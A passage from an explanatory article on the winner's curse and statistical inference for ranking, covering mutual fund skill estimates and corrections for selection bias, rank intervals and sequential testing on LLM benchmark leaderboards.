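The share of skilled funds amounts to about 12 funds and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using data only up to early 1990, the estimate was 14.4%. Over the whole period it was 9.6% before expenses, which suggested to the researchers that nearly all the managers who could beat the market kept the gains as fees or wasted them.

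The method also helped them choose funds. Each year from 1980, they formed a portfolio of funds with high estimated alphas, tightening the entry requirement when more of the apparent winners seemed lucky. The portfolio earned an alpha of 1.45% a year, more than earlier strategies that always bought the top tenth. The rough estimate of luck therefore had some practical value, though critics soon challenged it.

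### Why the zero-alpha share may be far too high

The method assumes that large p-values come only from zero-alpha funds. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argue that fund data are too noisy for this assumption to hold. A fund with a real but modest alpha often has a large p-value, and the method then counts it as a zero-alpha fund.

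They show this with a short calculation. A typical fund's monthly return has a standard deviation of about 5%, and the market and other known risks explain about 80% of the variance. With 384 months of data, the standard error of alpha is about 0.115% a month. A true alpha of 2% a year is about 0.17% a month, or about 1.5 standard errors. A fund with that alpha has a p-value above 0.5 about 20% of the time. Because the method doubles the number of p-values above 0.5, it classes about 40% of these funds as zero-alpha.

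Most funds have much shorter records. With realistic records, averaging 180 months, the method misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% a year, which is a large amount for an investor, and 90% of those with alphas of plus or minus 1%.

Adding funds didn't help, which Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou compare to weighing more people on a biased scale, where the average stays wrong. More months of data per fund did help, but with alphas of 1%, even 200 years would not have been enough. Realistic correlations between funds also made the estimates vary about five times as much, although Barras and colleagues had found their method robust to correlation.

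The original results also look inconsistent. Expenses average about 1% a year, so any fund with zero alpha after expenses must have a positive alpha before them. If 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have had a positive alpha before expenses, but the method found about 10%.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replied in a paper with the same main title, *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*. They reproduced the critics' results and showed that those results depend on the simulation's settings and the period its data covered. Reasonable changes to the settings reduced the bias considerably. With data up to 2018, the method misclassified 32% of funds with alphas of 2%, about half the critics' figure. They concluded that researchers should examine how their data are generated before using the method, especially when samples are small.

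The reply shows that the 65% figure is not a fixed property of the method, but misclassifying nearly a third of such funds is still a serious error. Because low power makes the estimated zero-alpha share too high, the true share was probably below 75.4%. That figure is best read as the share of funds whose alpha the data could not distinguish from zero.

### Not distinguishable does not mean equal

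Model comparisons have the same weakness. On 500 tasks, a true difference of 3 points between two models is about 1.5 standard errors, the same ratio as for a fund with an alpha of 2% and 384 months of data. The table shows how a model that is truly better than the current one would fare at the shortlist's level of noise.

| True lead | Tasks | Chance of detection, no correction | Chance of detection, Bonferroni for 20 comparisons | Share counted as equal by the π₀ method (λ = 0.5) |
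|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 500 | 12% | 1% | 90% |
| 3 points | 500 | 43% | 9% | 40% |
| 1 point | 2,000 | 25% | 3% | 66% |
| 3 points | 2,000 | 90% | 55% | 2% |

With 500 tasks and a strict correction, the buyer would miss a 3-point improvement more than nine times in ten. So the fact that Holm's procedure accepted none of the 20 candidates is poor evidence that none is better than the current model. Even with 2,000 tasks, the buyer would miss a 3-point improvement nearly half the time.

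*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that, for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Bonferroni's correction multiplied the number of tasks needed by about 2.11. Even without the correction, no pair separated by 2 points or less had enough tasks. Of the ten pairs that were 2 to 5 points apart, four had too few tasks without the correction and six had too few with it.

Whether such misses matter depends on their consequences. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, point out that the usual corrections limit false claims but don't account for missed ones. In their method, the researcher assumes that some share of the funds are skilled, builds artificial data on that assumption, and counts both kinds of error at different thresholds. An investor who considers a bad pick five times as costly as a missed opportunity can then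 choose a threshold that reflects that ratio.

A model buyer could do the same by redrawing tasks. If the next step is an easy retest, a false pick does little harm, but a good model dropped at this stage won't be considered again. The buyer should then use a lenient threshold and keep both A and B.

To claim that two models are equal for practical purposes, the buyer needs an equivalence test. The buyer first chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 2 points. The null hypothesis is then that the true gap is at least that large, rather than zero as usual, and the buyer has to reject it in each direction with a one-sided test. Models A and B, whose scores are only 0.6 points apart, would fail. At the 5% level, their results show only that the true gap is less than about 4 points. If the two models were exactly equal, the buyer would need about 4,500 tasks to have an 80% chance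 of showing that they are within 2 points.

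## Correcting the winner's score for having been selected

The buyer's results don't prove that model A is better than B, or better than the model now in use. The buyer may still have to pick one, and will then want to know what score to expect from it on new tasks. A's observed score of 74.6 is probably too high, because A came first out of 20.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two errors in such a score. Suppose A's true score is 72.5, but B is the best of the 20, with a true score of 73.0. The observed 74.6 is then 2.1 points above A's true score and 1.6 points above B's. The difference between the two errors, 0.5 points, is what the buyer loses by choosing A instead of B, which economists call regret. A buyer who chooses A gets A's true score, so the first error is the one to correct. Correcting it doesn't reduce the regret, because lowering A's score after the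 choice doesn't change which model the buyer chose.

### Shrinking scores towards the group average

The 20 scores differ partly because the models differ and partly because of luck. **Shrinkage** estimates how much of the spread is real and pulls every score towards the group average accordingly:

1. The average score is 70.0, and the variance of the scores around it is 4.79.
2. The luck that the models don't share is typically 1.45 points, which gives a noise variance of 1.45², or 2.10.
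3. The remaining 2.69 is the estimated variance of the true scores. Real differences therefore make up 2.69/4.79, or 0.56, of the observed variance. This share is the **reliability**.
4. Each model keeps 0.56 of its distance from the average.

Model A's score becomes 70.0 + 0.56 × 4.6 = 72.6, and model B's becomes 70.0 + 0.56 × 4.0 = 72.2. At the bottom of the table, model T rises from 65.8 to 67.6.

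Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes because it estimates how the true scores are spread from the data. It needs no extra adjustment for the number of candidates. In a group like this one, models that score 4.6 points above the group's mean have true scores about 2.6 points above it on average, whether or not they came first. A larger group is only more likely to contain a score that extreme.

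Shrinkage leaves the order of these 20 models unchanged because their scores are equally noisy, but it can reorder models when some scores are noisier than others. If a 21st model attempted only 100 of the tasks and scored 5 points above the group's average on them, its noise variance would be about 10.5 and its reliability 0.2. Shrinkage would then reduce its lead over the average to 1 point, placing it behind both A and B.

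The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent draws and that the marks of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation were 0.3, A's corrected score would be 71.8, and if it were 0.7, the score would be 73.4. The calculation also assumes that the true scores look like draws from a single bell curve, with no prior reason to expect A to stand out. If A belonged to a new generation of models and the other 19 to an old one, shrinkage would pull A towards a group it doesn't belong to. Berman and colleagues warn of this error, and they also warn that a small group gives a poor estimate of the true spread. With 20 models, the observed variance of 4.79 has a standard error of about 1.6, and a change of that size in either direction could move A's corrected score as low as 71.6 or as high as 73.1.

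Even if all the assumptions hold, A's true score could easily differ from 72.6 by a couple of points. Shrinkage doesn't remove the luck that all 20 models share. When that luck is included, the corrected score has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

Tweedie's formula drops the assumption of a bell curve for the true scores:

corrected score = observed score + (noise variance) × (slope of the logarithm of the density of observed scores)

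The density describes how thickly the observed scores cluster around each value. It falls above the main cluster, so its slope there is negative and the correction is downward. If a few strong models formed a second cluster around 80, the formula could move a model at 79 up towards them instead of down towards 70. For bell-shaped scores, the formula gives the same 72.6 for A. But 20 scores are far too few to estimate the density's slope at its edge, so the formula suits collections of hundreds or thousands of scores.

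Cornell's estimate that a fund 10 points ahead of its peers has a skill advantage of 0.8 points is shrinkage with a reliability of 0.08. Harvey and Liu (2018), in *Detecting repeatable performance*, developed a fuller version for funds. They treated the true alphas as draws from a common distribution, estimated that distribution from all the funds together, and used it to forecast each fund's alpha. Their forecasts were more accurate on later returns than the usual ones, which use only each fund's own returns. A 2016 version of the paper estimated that over 10% of funds had positive alphas, far above the 0.6% that Barras and colleagues classed as skilled. Pooling the data can detect small amounts of skill spread over many funds, even if no single fund would pass a test on its own.

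### Why redrawing all the tasks finds too little luck

The buyer could instead estimate the overstatement with a bootstrap. In each redraw of 500 tasks, the buyer notes which model wins and how far that model's score exceeds its score on the original tasks. The average excess over thousands of redraws estimates how much winning inflates a score.

This ordinary bootstrap underestimates the overstatement when models are nearly tied, because it treats the observed scores as the true ones. If two models are equally good, one will still be ahead by chance, and the bootstrap treats that gap as real. The leading model then wins most of the redraws, with less help from luck. For two equal models, the bootstrap's estimate averages only 71% of the true overstatement. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the accidental gap and the noise in the redraws shrink at the same rate. The usual theory of the bootstrap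 requires a smooth function, but the higher of two scores is a function with a kink where the scores are equal.

Xu and colleagues avoid most of the problem by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark has. Smaller sets of tasks are noisier while the accidental gap stays the same size, so models that are nearly tied behave that way in the redraws. For a benchmark of N tasks, their method works as follows:

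1. Draw m tasks with replacement, keeping all the models' marks on each task together. They set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
2. Rank the models on those m tasks.
3. For each rank, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the redraw.
4. Repeat 5,000 times, average the differences for each rank, and multiply by √(m/N) to return to the noise level of the full benchmark.
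5. Subtract the result from the observed score at that rank.

In one formula, the adjustment for rank k is

b(k) = √(m/N) × average of (redraw score of the model ranked k − that model's full score)

The adjustment depends only on a model's rank, and models with equal scores each get the average of their ranks' adjustments. The method needs independent tasks but makes no assumption about how the true scores are spread or how the models' luck is related. For the buyer's shortlist, with bell-shaped errors and the usual correlation of 0.5, the adjustment for first place is about 1.6 points, which would put A at 73.0.

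No rule gives the ideal m. When two models are equally good, the method removes 1/√(1 + m/N) of the overstatement, which is 81% when m is 268 tasks and 96% when m is 41. But a small m also obscures real differences between models, so the method can subtract too much. Xu and colleagues simulated two models whose true scores were 10 points apart. The better one nearly always won, so luck inflated its score by less than 0.01 points, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points with m = 268 and 0.82 with m = 41. In further simulations, m = N^0.9 was within 8% of the most accurate choice, except when all the models were tied and smaller redraws did better.

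### What the correction does to public leaderboards

On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues' correction lowers both to 78.3%. The third entry falls from 78.8% to 78.2%, so most of the leaders' advantage disappears.

Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than this 0.9-point correction, which is a reason for caution about small records. But the correction can't show whether any particular increase was real. It applies to the leaders in February 2026, and the earlier record-holders' scores were inflated too, so part of the inflation cancels when a new record is compared with the old one. Testing a particular record would require both models' results on each task.

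Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. The table shows some of the 14. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service, WildBench uses prompts from real users, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Corrected (%) | Models in the top tier |
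|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The two benchmarks with 50 tasks need the largest corrections. The telecom benchmark needs little correction despite its size, because its leader is well ahead. Some of the data are old (the LiveBench results date from April 2025 and the WildBench results from August 2024), so the table is more informative about the benchmarks than about today's models.

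Xu and colleagues build the top tiers from the same redraws. For each model, they drop the highest and lowest 10% of its ranks across the redraws, which leaves an 80% interval. Starting from the top of the leaderboard, they add models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third entry did in 26.4%. Both leaders' intervals run from rank 1 to rank 6, and 13 models have intervals that include rank 6.

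The tier's size of 13 models depends on choices that have no single right answer. It grows to 24 models with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. It falls to four in a version that moves all the tasks from one code repository up or down together, although with only 12 repositories that version is little more than a stress test. The score correction varies much less. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of redrawing the tasks, and the correction for first place alone, before averaging over the tie, was between 1.12 and 1.20 points in all three. Other methods of measuring uncertainty in ranks have stronger guarantees.

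### How accurate the correction is

To check the method on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They picked the winner on one half, corrected its score, and compared the result with the same model's score on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18.

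The correction worked much worse on some benchmarks than it did on average. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the winner's score was still 3.2 points too high after the correction. On the airline tasks, the correction was too large and turned a 4.4-point overstatement into a 1.6-point understatement. On two benchmarks with clear leaders, the corrected scores were further from the truth than the uncorrected ones.

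Real benchmarks never reveal the true scores, so Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified and compared four corrections.

| Correction | Average overstatement left (points) | Typical size of the error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

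The best methods remove nearly all of the average overstatement, but the typical error falls only from about 2 points to 1.6. The remaining error is ordinary noise, which no correction for selection can remove.

Shrinkage did badly here, probably because of the group it was applied to. The 173 entries range from very weak to very strong, so their scores vary far more than luck alone would cause, and the method treats almost all the differences as real. That is correct for the leaderboard as a whole but not for the few close rivals at the top. The version in the simulation also did not account for the luck that models share. Shrinkage is better suited to a shortlist like the buyer's, where every candidate is a serious contender.

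Xu and colleagues take the published answers and judges' marks as given, and note that rerunning the models or judges could add further variation. The redraws include run-to-run noise that is independent from task to task, because it affects the marks, but they don't account for problems that affect a whole run, such as a faulty server or a lenient judge. The method also doesn't correct for contamination, selective reporting or repeated tuning.

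### Considering only the cases in which A wins

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) instead gives a method for working out what the buyer can infer from A's score, given that A won.

The buyer first works out the lowest score with which A would still have placed first. If A had scored 1.2 points less, B would typically have scored about 0.6 less, because half of the bad luck would have been shared, and the two would have tied at 73.4. A's possible winning scores therefore follow a bell curve cut off below 73.4. The buyer then estimates A's true score as 72.9, the value for which half of A's winning scores would be above the observed 74.6 and half below. Statisticians call such an estimate median-unbiased because it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

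The 95% interval contains the true scores for which 74.6 would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low as a winning score. It runs from 61.4 to 78.4, while the uncorrected interval runs from 70.6 to 78.6. The lower limit is so low because the calculation considers only cases where A wins. If A's true score were 62, it would almost never win, and when it did, its score would usually be barely above 73.4. But it would reach 74.6 in about 3% of those wins, which is just often enough to keep 62 inside the interval.

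The result depends heavily on the runner-up. If B had scored 72.4 instead of 74.0, the cut-off would fall to 70.2, A's estimate would stay at almost exactly 74.6, and the interval would run from 69.9 to 78.6. The shrinkage estimate would hardly change, because it uses the whole group and not just the closest rival. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple rule for independent candidates that shows the same weakness. The winner can be shown to beat a fixed standard at the 10% level only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the next smallest. Against the current model, B's p-value is 0.025, so by this rough guide A's would have to be below 0.0025, and it is 0.012.

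Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid that prevents extremely wide intervals. It starts with intervals wide enough to cover all 20 true scores at once and applies the conditional method only within them. If the buyer allows those first intervals a 0.5% chance of error, A's runs from about 67.1 to 82.1, so the final interval can't extend below 67.1. The hybrid has two drawbacks. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that its 95% guarantee holds only on average over all the models that might have won, not for A in particular. Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that the hybrid can't quite return to the ordinary interval even if the winner is far ahead, because the first intervals use up part of the error allowance.

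An average guarantee is good enough for an operator who wants to know whether the top score has risen since last year, whichever model holds it. A buyer about to sign a contract for A has reason to want a guarantee that applies when A wins. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get one without very wide intervals. The buyer picks a model at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the score. With the setting from their simulations, the buyer would choose A about 65% of the time, B 28% and one of the others 6%. Because the buyer knows these probabilities exactly, the correction is more precise. In simulations of head-to-head contests between closely matched players, the standard conditional intervals were about twice as long as those from this method. However, the buyer must commit to the lottery before choosing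 and accept the result.

### Five bond funds and a charity appeal

Conditional corrections can be tiny. In *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing*, Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025) studied 371 bond funds from 2000 to April 2024 and used Holm's procedure to pick out five with significantly positive alphas. They then corrected the five alphas for having passed the test. Four fell by less than 3%, and the fifth, the only one whose corrected interval included zero, fell by about 10%.

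The corrections were small because most of the five funds had passed a very strict test by a wide margin, so they had needed little luck. This doesn't show that their managers are skilled, because all five risk factors in the study come from the share market, and a fund that earned good returns from bonds in general could also show a positive alpha.

Correction can change an estimate much more when it only just passes the significance test. Dzemski and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which a charity offered some potential donors a matching grant. Two of the four groups of donors responded significantly. In one group, the estimated effect was 0.072 standard deviations and hardly changed after correction. In the other, it was 0.053, only just significant, and the corrected estimate was slightly negative. Under Bonferroni's procedure, a stricter test that this estimate passed even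 more narrowly, the corrected effect fell to −0.109. Such a large change mainly shows that we can learn little about the size of the effect from these data.

### Choosing on some tasks and scoring on others

The simplest correction is to choose the winner on 250 of the tasks and report its score on the other 250. The second half did not influence the choice, so the score on it is unbiased.

Splitting the tasks to get a score that selection hasn't inflated has two drawbacks. The standard error of the reported score rises from 2.05 to 2.9 points, and the buyer chooses a slightly worse model on average. If the true scores are spread as the shrinkage calculation suggests, the winner on 250 tasks would have an average true score of about 71.9, which is 0.4 points lower than the 72.3 for the winner on all 500.

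The buyer can recover some of the lost precision by cross-fitting, which means swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two results. But if A wins on one half and B on the other, the average describes neither model. The splitting method in Xu and colleagues' simulation avoids this by using all the tasks to choose the winner. It uses 200 random splits only to estimate how much winning inflates a score, then multiplies that estimate by √½ because a full benchmark is less noisy than half of one.

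Splitting removes the winner's curse only if the scores are unbiased. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, confirm that simple averages over a fixed list of options meet this condition, which covers the buyer's 20 models. Splitting can fail when the scores come from a statistical model that predicts results nobody observed. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of about 60%, and splitting the data did not prevent such errors. A company would run a similar risk if it built a system to send each question to the model predicted to answer it best, then judged the system by predicted scores instead of running it.

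### Which correction to use

For model A, shrinkage gives 72.6, the bootstrap with fewer tasks 73.0 and the conditional method 72.9. These estimates are this close partly by luck, since the conditional estimate would have been 74.6 if the runner-up had been weaker. But all three suggest that A's score of 74.6 is about 2 points too high.

Berman and colleagues compared many such methods in simulated experiments with two options, and none was best in every situation. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar, while the uncorrected score was the most accurate when one was far better. Picking the option with the highest score was the best way to decide which to use. They also warn that corrections tend to add noise, which can make it harder to show that a winner beats the option already in use.

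Shrinkage is a sensible default for this buyer, who has 20 close rivals and equally noisy scores. For a long public leaderboard with task-by-task results, the bootstrap with fewer tasks is safer because it doesn't depend on how the weak models are spread. Someone who has only the winning score and the number of attempts can still put a limit on the correction. If all 20 models were equally good, the top score would be 2.7 points too high on average, so a cautious reader could lower A's score to about 71.9.

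The correction can change whether a buyer decides to switch models. A scored 4.6 points higher than the current model. The current model's score of 70.0 equals the average of the 20 candidates, so it needs no correction if the model is comparable to them. In that case, the expected improvement from switching to A is only about 2.6 points, and the buyer should weigh the cost of switching against that smaller gain.

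## Finding which models could be the best, and choosing among them

With 500 tasks, the buyer can rule out some of the 20 models but can't say with confidence which is the best. The buyer can choose among the remaining models by weighing their expected scores against price and other considerations.

### Why separate error bars are not enough

Many leaderboards print a 95% interval beside each score, and readers check whether the top models' intervals overlap. This check is too strict for comparing two models. Each interval on the shortlist extends about 4 points either way, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than about 8 points. A paired comparison planned in advance can tell two models apart when their scores differ by about 4 points.

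*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests how well models identify the meaning of a word in context, uses paired tests to compare models with close scores. It also reports that paired tests often find no significant difference between models whose intervals don't overlap. That can't happen with ordinary symmetric intervals, because the error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate errors. It could happen if the paired test also corrected for the number of comparisons.

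The overlap check also ignores the other candidates. The claim that A is the best involves 19 comparisons at once, and the buyer singles out A only because it came first. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measured how often such claims are right. It used simulations in which the true order was known, calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of open models. When it redrew the prompts, the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

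These percentages show how hard it is to identify the best model, but not how much worse a wrong choice would be. If 30 models are almost equally good, the best of them will come first only about once in 30 evaluations, but a buyer who picks one of the others still gets a model that is almost as good.

### Listing the models that could be the best

**Multiple comparisons with the best** is a method that keeps every model whose distance behind the leader could be due to luck. The buyer keeps a model if

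(best score among the other models) − (its own score) ≤ d × (standard error of a difference)

For 20 models with equally correlated marks, d is about 2.63 at the 95% level, which gives a limit of about 5.4 points. If all 20 models were equally good, a given model would trail its highest-scoring rival by more than this limit only 5% of the time. A model that was truly better than the rest would do so even less often, so the rule drops the truly best model at most 5% of the time.

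The buyer keeps 12 of the 20 models, A through L. Model L trails A by 5.0 points, and model N, which the buyer drops, trails by 5.6. Model M is almost exactly at the cutoff.

A buyer who has each model's score on every task can estimate the limits by resampling whole tasks, without assuming equal correlations. *The Leaderboard Lottery* did this for its simulated leaderboards. Its lists of possible best models contained the actual best model at least 95% of the time, but they were long, with 8 to 35 models each.

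Economists often use a related method from Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*. It narrows the list step by step:

1. Test whether all the remaining models are equally good.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the model that looks worst and test again.
3. Stop when the test no longer rejects. The models that remain are the **model confidence set**.

The set contains the best model with the chosen level of confidence. Hansen and colleagues compare it to a confidence interval, because uninformative data produce a large set and informative data a small one. If the buyer bases the test on the largest gap between any two models, the procedure removes T, then S. The largest remaining gap is A's lead of 6.8 points over R. Luck could produce a gap of up to about 7.1 points among 18 equal models, so the procedure stops with A to R still in the set. This leaves six more models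 than the other method, because the test uses the gaps between all pairs instead of only each model's distance to the best. Both lists have the same guarantee, so the shorter one is more useful to this buyer.

### Ranges for a model's rank

A developer may want to know whether its model is in the top five, even if it isn't the best. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe how to calculate a range of possible ranks from the differences between models. For model A, the steps are:

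1. Calculate an interval for A's lead over each of the other 19 models, wide enough that all 19 intervals are right at once 95% of the time. Each extends about 5.9 points either way.
2. Count the models that are clearly better than A, which is none, and those that are clearly worse, which is six (O to T).
3. A's best possible rank is one plus the number of clearly better models, or 1. Its worst is 20 minus the number of clearly worse models, or 14.

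This range is valid only if the buyer chose A before seeing the scores. A buyer who looks at A because it came first needs intervals that hold for all 190 pairs at once. These extend about 7.3 points, so A's range becomes 1 to 18.

| Method | What is true at least 95% of the time | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple comparisons with the best | The list contains the best model | A to L |
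| Model confidence set | The set contains the best model | A to R |
| Rank range for one model chosen in advance | The range contains that model's true rank | A: 1–14 |
| Rank ranges for all models at once | All 20 ranges contain the true ranks | A: 1–18, B: 1–19, S: 2–20, T: 3–20, all others: 1–20 |

Many leaderboards use a simpler method, the ordinary bootstrap, which redraws the tasks, ranks the models again each time and reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found that this works only when no models are tied. In simulations with ties, the ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges based on pairwise tests. As with the winner's curse, the problem is that accidental gaps between scores are treated as real. Xu and colleagues, who found 13 models in the top tier of SWE-bench Verified,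 reduce this problem by drawing fewer tasks each time.

Neuhof and Benjamini also calculated rank ranges for 45 models from 140,000 votes on Arena. About half matched the "rank spread" that Arena publishes, and the rest were wider than Arena's. Arena's ranges are therefore better read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### Leaderboards that people check continually

All these guarantees assume that the operator fixes the number of tasks in advance and checks the results only once. In practice, an operator may check after every batch and stop when the leader seems clear. Each check is another chance for a false difference to appear by luck. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated an operator checking the results of six equally good models 200 times per run. Standard rank ranges, designed for a 5% error rate, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs,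 depending on the test. With a single planned check, they were wrong in less than 4% of runs.

Khosravi and Huo's own method made a false claim in 1.6% of the runs. It measures the evidence for each pair of models with imaginary gamblers. To test whether A is better than B, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction λ of it on A in every task. After each task,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (A's mark − B's mark))

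If both models pass or both fail, nothing changes. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 units, however often the operator looks.

The method averages the wealth of five gamblers, who bet between 3% and 50% of their money. In the earlier example, where A alone passed 54 tasks and B alone passed 51, the gamblers' average wealth would end at about 0.56 units, less than they started with, so there would be no evidence that A is better.

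For more than two models, the method starts with every possible ordering, including ties. It discards an ordering once the average wealth of the gamblers who should be losing money under it reaches 20 units. It then reports only conclusions that hold in every remaining ordering, such as which ranks a model could have or whether it belongs in the top three.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, it had confirmed 50% of the real differences among the 20 highest-scoring models. At the same point in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it had confirmed none. Identifying the top three of the 395 models on MMLU took only 6.2% of the full evaluation, because the operator could stop testing weak models early. However, at an early look planned in advance, the method has less power than standard methods and finds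 fewer differences.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to repeated runs of a whole benchmark. The researchers tested ten small open models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their method separated 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, while the best competing method with the same guarantee needed six. On ACEBench, a test of how well models use software tools, it still could not separate the top two models after 20 runs. The method can also require a minimum lead. It confirmed that Granite-4.1-8B was better than Phi-4 on GSM8K, but not by at least 1 point, because the observed gap was only 0.71.

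In both papers, the results on real data are about the questions in a fixed benchmark. Gao and colleagues' method accounts for prediction noise but not data noise, so it can't show which model would do better on new questions. Khosravi and Huo's method can be used for new questions if the tasks are a random sample. But in their tests on real benchmarks, it had confirmed 99% of the differences among the top 20 models by the end of MMLU, largely because no questions were left to run. Their method also needs a list of models fixed in advance, so it can't be used on a public leaderboard that adds new models every week.

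*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) adapts Hansen and colleagues' method so that it remains valid when results are checked continually. The adapted method lists the models that could be the best but doesn't give ranges for the others. The paper's examples are forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

### Rankings that depend on the prompts and benchmarks

A single ranking may hide that different models are best for different uses. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) used Arena votes to rank ten models for different kinds of prompt. Qwen-Max had an estimated rank of 2 for complex coding prompts, with a range of 1 to 3, and an estimated rank of 9 for creative prompts, with a range of 4 to 10. Grok-4 ranked last for the coding prompts and first for the creative ones.

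Some of these differences are large enough to matter to a buyer with one main use. But the researchers calculated a 95% range for each of ten models in each of ten single categories, so about five of the 100 ranges would be wrong on average even if every assumption held. A buyer who cares about coding should therefore choose the coding category before seeing any results.

Rankings can also be less certain under the conditions a buyer cares about. In a separate comparison of five older models, Avelar Menendez and colleagues found a clear winner for short prompts but couldn't distinguish between any of the models on prompts longer than about 1,130 tokens (word fragments). The models may still differ on long prompts. The method assumes that a model's rating changes linearly with prompt length, and its estimates become less precise as prompts get longer.

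Neuhof and Benjamini use the differences between subjects to predict a model's rank on a new subject. They calculate the model's range of ranks on each subject already tested, then set aside the most extreme upper and lower limits. On MMLU, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a fairly stable rank, but the other models' ranks varied with the subject.

The choice of benchmarks affects any ranking that combines several of them. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected developers' published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. When they added extra copies of some benchmarks and gave every entry equal weight, models moved an average of 1.95 places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places. Two places out of 354 is a small shift, but it could change which model comes first. A bigger problem is that developers had published only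 10.3% of the possible scores, so most models can't be compared on the same tests.

Small changes can reorder models with close scores. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues) showed that rankings on multiple-choice tests are highly sensitive to minor details of the format. The Decoder reported on a study by Huang and colleagues in which removing two human votes, out of tens of thousands, changed which model came first. This mainly means that the top two were almost tied. On the buyer's shortlist, removing four tasks that A passed and B failed would put B in first place.

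### The top scorer is usually still the best single choice

A list of 12 possible winners doesn't mean that the 12 are equally likely to be the best. With shrinkage, the buyer can estimate the chance that a particular rival is truly better than A:

chance = Φ( −√reliability × (A's lead) / (standard error of a difference) )

Φ is again the area under the bell curve. For model B, the reliability is 0.56, the lead is 0.6 points and the standard error is 2.05 points. This gives Φ(−0.22), or about 41%.

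| Model | Distance behind A (points) | Chance of being truly better than A | Expected loss from choosing it instead of A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 41% | 0.3 |
| C | 2.2 | 21% | 1.2 |
| F | 3.6 | 9% | 2.0 |
| J | 4.6 | 5% | 2.6 |
| L | 5.0 | 3% | 2.8 |

Model A has a 59% chance of being better than B, and each of the other models is less likely than B to beat it. So if all the scores are equally noisy and the buyer knows nothing else about the models, A is more likely than any other model to be the best of the 20, though its chance is only about 45%.

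A's observed score is about 2 points too high because of luck, but a buyer who chooses A loses only about 0.6 points on average compared with a buyer who always knows the best model. The loss is small because the models most likely to be better than A are probably only slightly better. Both figures depend on the same assumptions as the shrinkage calculation, including a correlation of 0.5 between models' marks.

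### When the top scorer is the wrong choice

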